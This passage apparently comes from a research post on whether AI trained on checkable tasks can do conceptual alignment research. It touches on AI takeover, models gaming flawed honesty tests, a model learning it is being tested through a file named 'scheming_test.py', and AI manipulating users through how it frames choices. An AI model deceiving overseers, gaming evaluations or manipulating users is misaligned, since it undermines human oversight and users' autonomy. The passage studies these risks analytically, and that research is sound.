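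The model leaves out the possibility that danger also depends on conceptual skill. Carlsmith expects that an AI system capable of taking control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because it would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. On this view, the ability to do this research will exist before a takeover, and the hard part will be getting AI to use it for us. The argument is less reassuring about other kinds of catastrophe. Breaking into computers, for example, doesn't require good philosophy, and programs can check whether an attempt succeeded.

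Weak transfer would also slow AI development, since building more capable models also takes research judgment. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. But AI developers can compensate for poor judgment by trying many ideas and keeping whatever raises a benchmark score. Automated researchers have already made progress on safety problems this way when people gave them a benchmark to improve. No benchmark measures whether a plan to control a much more capable system would work, so weak judgment would probably slow the conceptual part of safety research more than it slowed AI development.

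There is almost no evidence about how large *t* is for the questions that matter. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant guessed that a model would most likely need 3 to 10 times as many samples from a checkable task to improve as much on a nearby hard-to-check task as it would from direct training. Their example was training on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. Another participant guessed that tasks without a check get less than 10% of the improvement. Nobody had measured either figure, and they aren't directly comparable, because the first compares amounts of training and the second compares sizes of improvement.

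If the first guess held for conceptual questions, the result would be encouraging. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored answers. If 10 of them taught as much as one directly scored answer, they would be equivalent to about 530,000 directly scored answers, while LMCA has only 1,461 critiques. Training on mathematics would be more useful than those critiques unless it took about 3,600 or more samples to match one. But the guess was about comparing proofs, which is still close to mathematics. Judging a safety plan could require far more samples, and if mathematics doesn't teach the necessary skill at all, no number would be enough. The participant who made the guess also noted that returns diminish, so the ratio wouldn't stay constant.

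### Using experiments to improve the grading

Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because AI could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice them. They could also study how training generalizes by training a model on easy problems and testing it on somewhat harder ones that people can still grade. Good performance on those would be some evidence about how the model will do on problems people can't grade.

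Better grading of conceptual work would make weak transfer from mathematics less important, because companies could reward that work directly. Developing better grading methods needs AI that is good at experiments, which current training seems likely to produce.

Bowkis and colleagues question the last step, the transfer from tasks that people can grade to tasks they can't. Suppose a company wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The company can't score those designs reliably, so it trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn to predict misleading results very well. Its success in training would look the same either way, so the company would need to judge the experiments themselves to find out. The same problem limits the proposal to train models to predict whether safety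 methods work.

They also expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on people's approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. There may also be errors that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it was being tested.

Other sciences often recover from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, but physicists gave up the idea after experiments failed to detect the ether and Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. With a superintelligent system, researchers might discover the error only when it causes a catastrophe.

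One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges a small part of the dispute. In the 2026 paper, Geoffrey Irving, who led the original proposal in 2018, and his co-authors conclude that existing versions don't handle correlated evidence well. Debate works best when a conclusion depends on a chain of claims and an opponent can show that one is false. In the example of the ten papers, every individual claim might survive challenge, and the judge would still have to decide to what extent the papers were likely to be right or wrong together.

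Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, to see whether AI assistance closes the gap. The two sides differ mainly over how far good results would generalize. Finding planted errors is encouraging, but somebody had to know about those errors to plant them. Carlsmith wants AI to match the best human researchers while working much faster, which is a more modest goal than proving research correct. He thinks people can recognize work of that quality more easily than they can settle the underlying questions. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI-written work may contain more hidden mistakes than human work that looks equally good to a reviewer.

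### What knowing the size of transfer would settle

Some disagreements are about transfer. Dai is suspicious of the assumption that the same AI methods will work equally well for science and philosophy, since people seem to make progress in the two fields differently and understand the methods of science much better. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another. Evidence that training on mathematics and science greatly improves an AI's philosophical arguments would count against Dai's suspicion.

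In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog sees a real possibility that superintelligent AI will be good at philosophy by default, much as people can do some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction. But this analogy is only a reason to expect AI to be about as good at philosophy as people are, and Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of resolving such questions.

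A plan that Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman also depends on something like transfer. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different rules for reasoning, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would find out which system was most accurate on questions that can be checked, then trust it on questions that can't. The plan fails if the best rules differ between the two kinds of question. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that good reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent. In ethics, a system that began with the wrong intuitions could follow the best rules and still reach the wrong view.

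Other disagreements would remain even if transfer turned out to be strong. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy eventually, but he worries more about whether it will be disposed to reason in ways that people would endorse. Suppose an AI system can predict that a user will agree to a plan described one way and refuse the same plan described another way. It has to decide which descriptions would be manipulative, and asking the user doesn't help, because the wording of that question could also determine the answer. There may be no objectively correct standard for what counts as manipulative, only one that people would accept on reflection, and a model could reason flawlessly and still settle on a different one.

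Strong transfer also wouldn't guarantee help with what Dai calls "illegible problems", which he discusses in Forethought's June 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*. These are crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed. People can't ask a model about a problem they haven't noticed or include it in a test, so the model would have to raise it unprompted.

Dai's worry about false confidence applies most if transfer is modest. He thinks almost nobody trusts today's AI to do philosophy, which limits the harm it can do. If models seemed to improve much more than they had, many people might start to trust them and be hard to dissuade. A persuasive model with poor judgment could then set back an inquiry by making a bad answer look settled. An accurate measurement of transfer would help people decide how much to trust a model, but only if they gave the measurement more weight than the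 model's arguments.

If transfer were weak, people would still disagree about what to do. Dai thinks a pause might have to last for decades. Carlsmith also thinks slowing the development of dangerous capabilities is extremely important, but he doubts that countries and companies will manage a long pause, so he puts a lot of effort into making automated research work within a short one.
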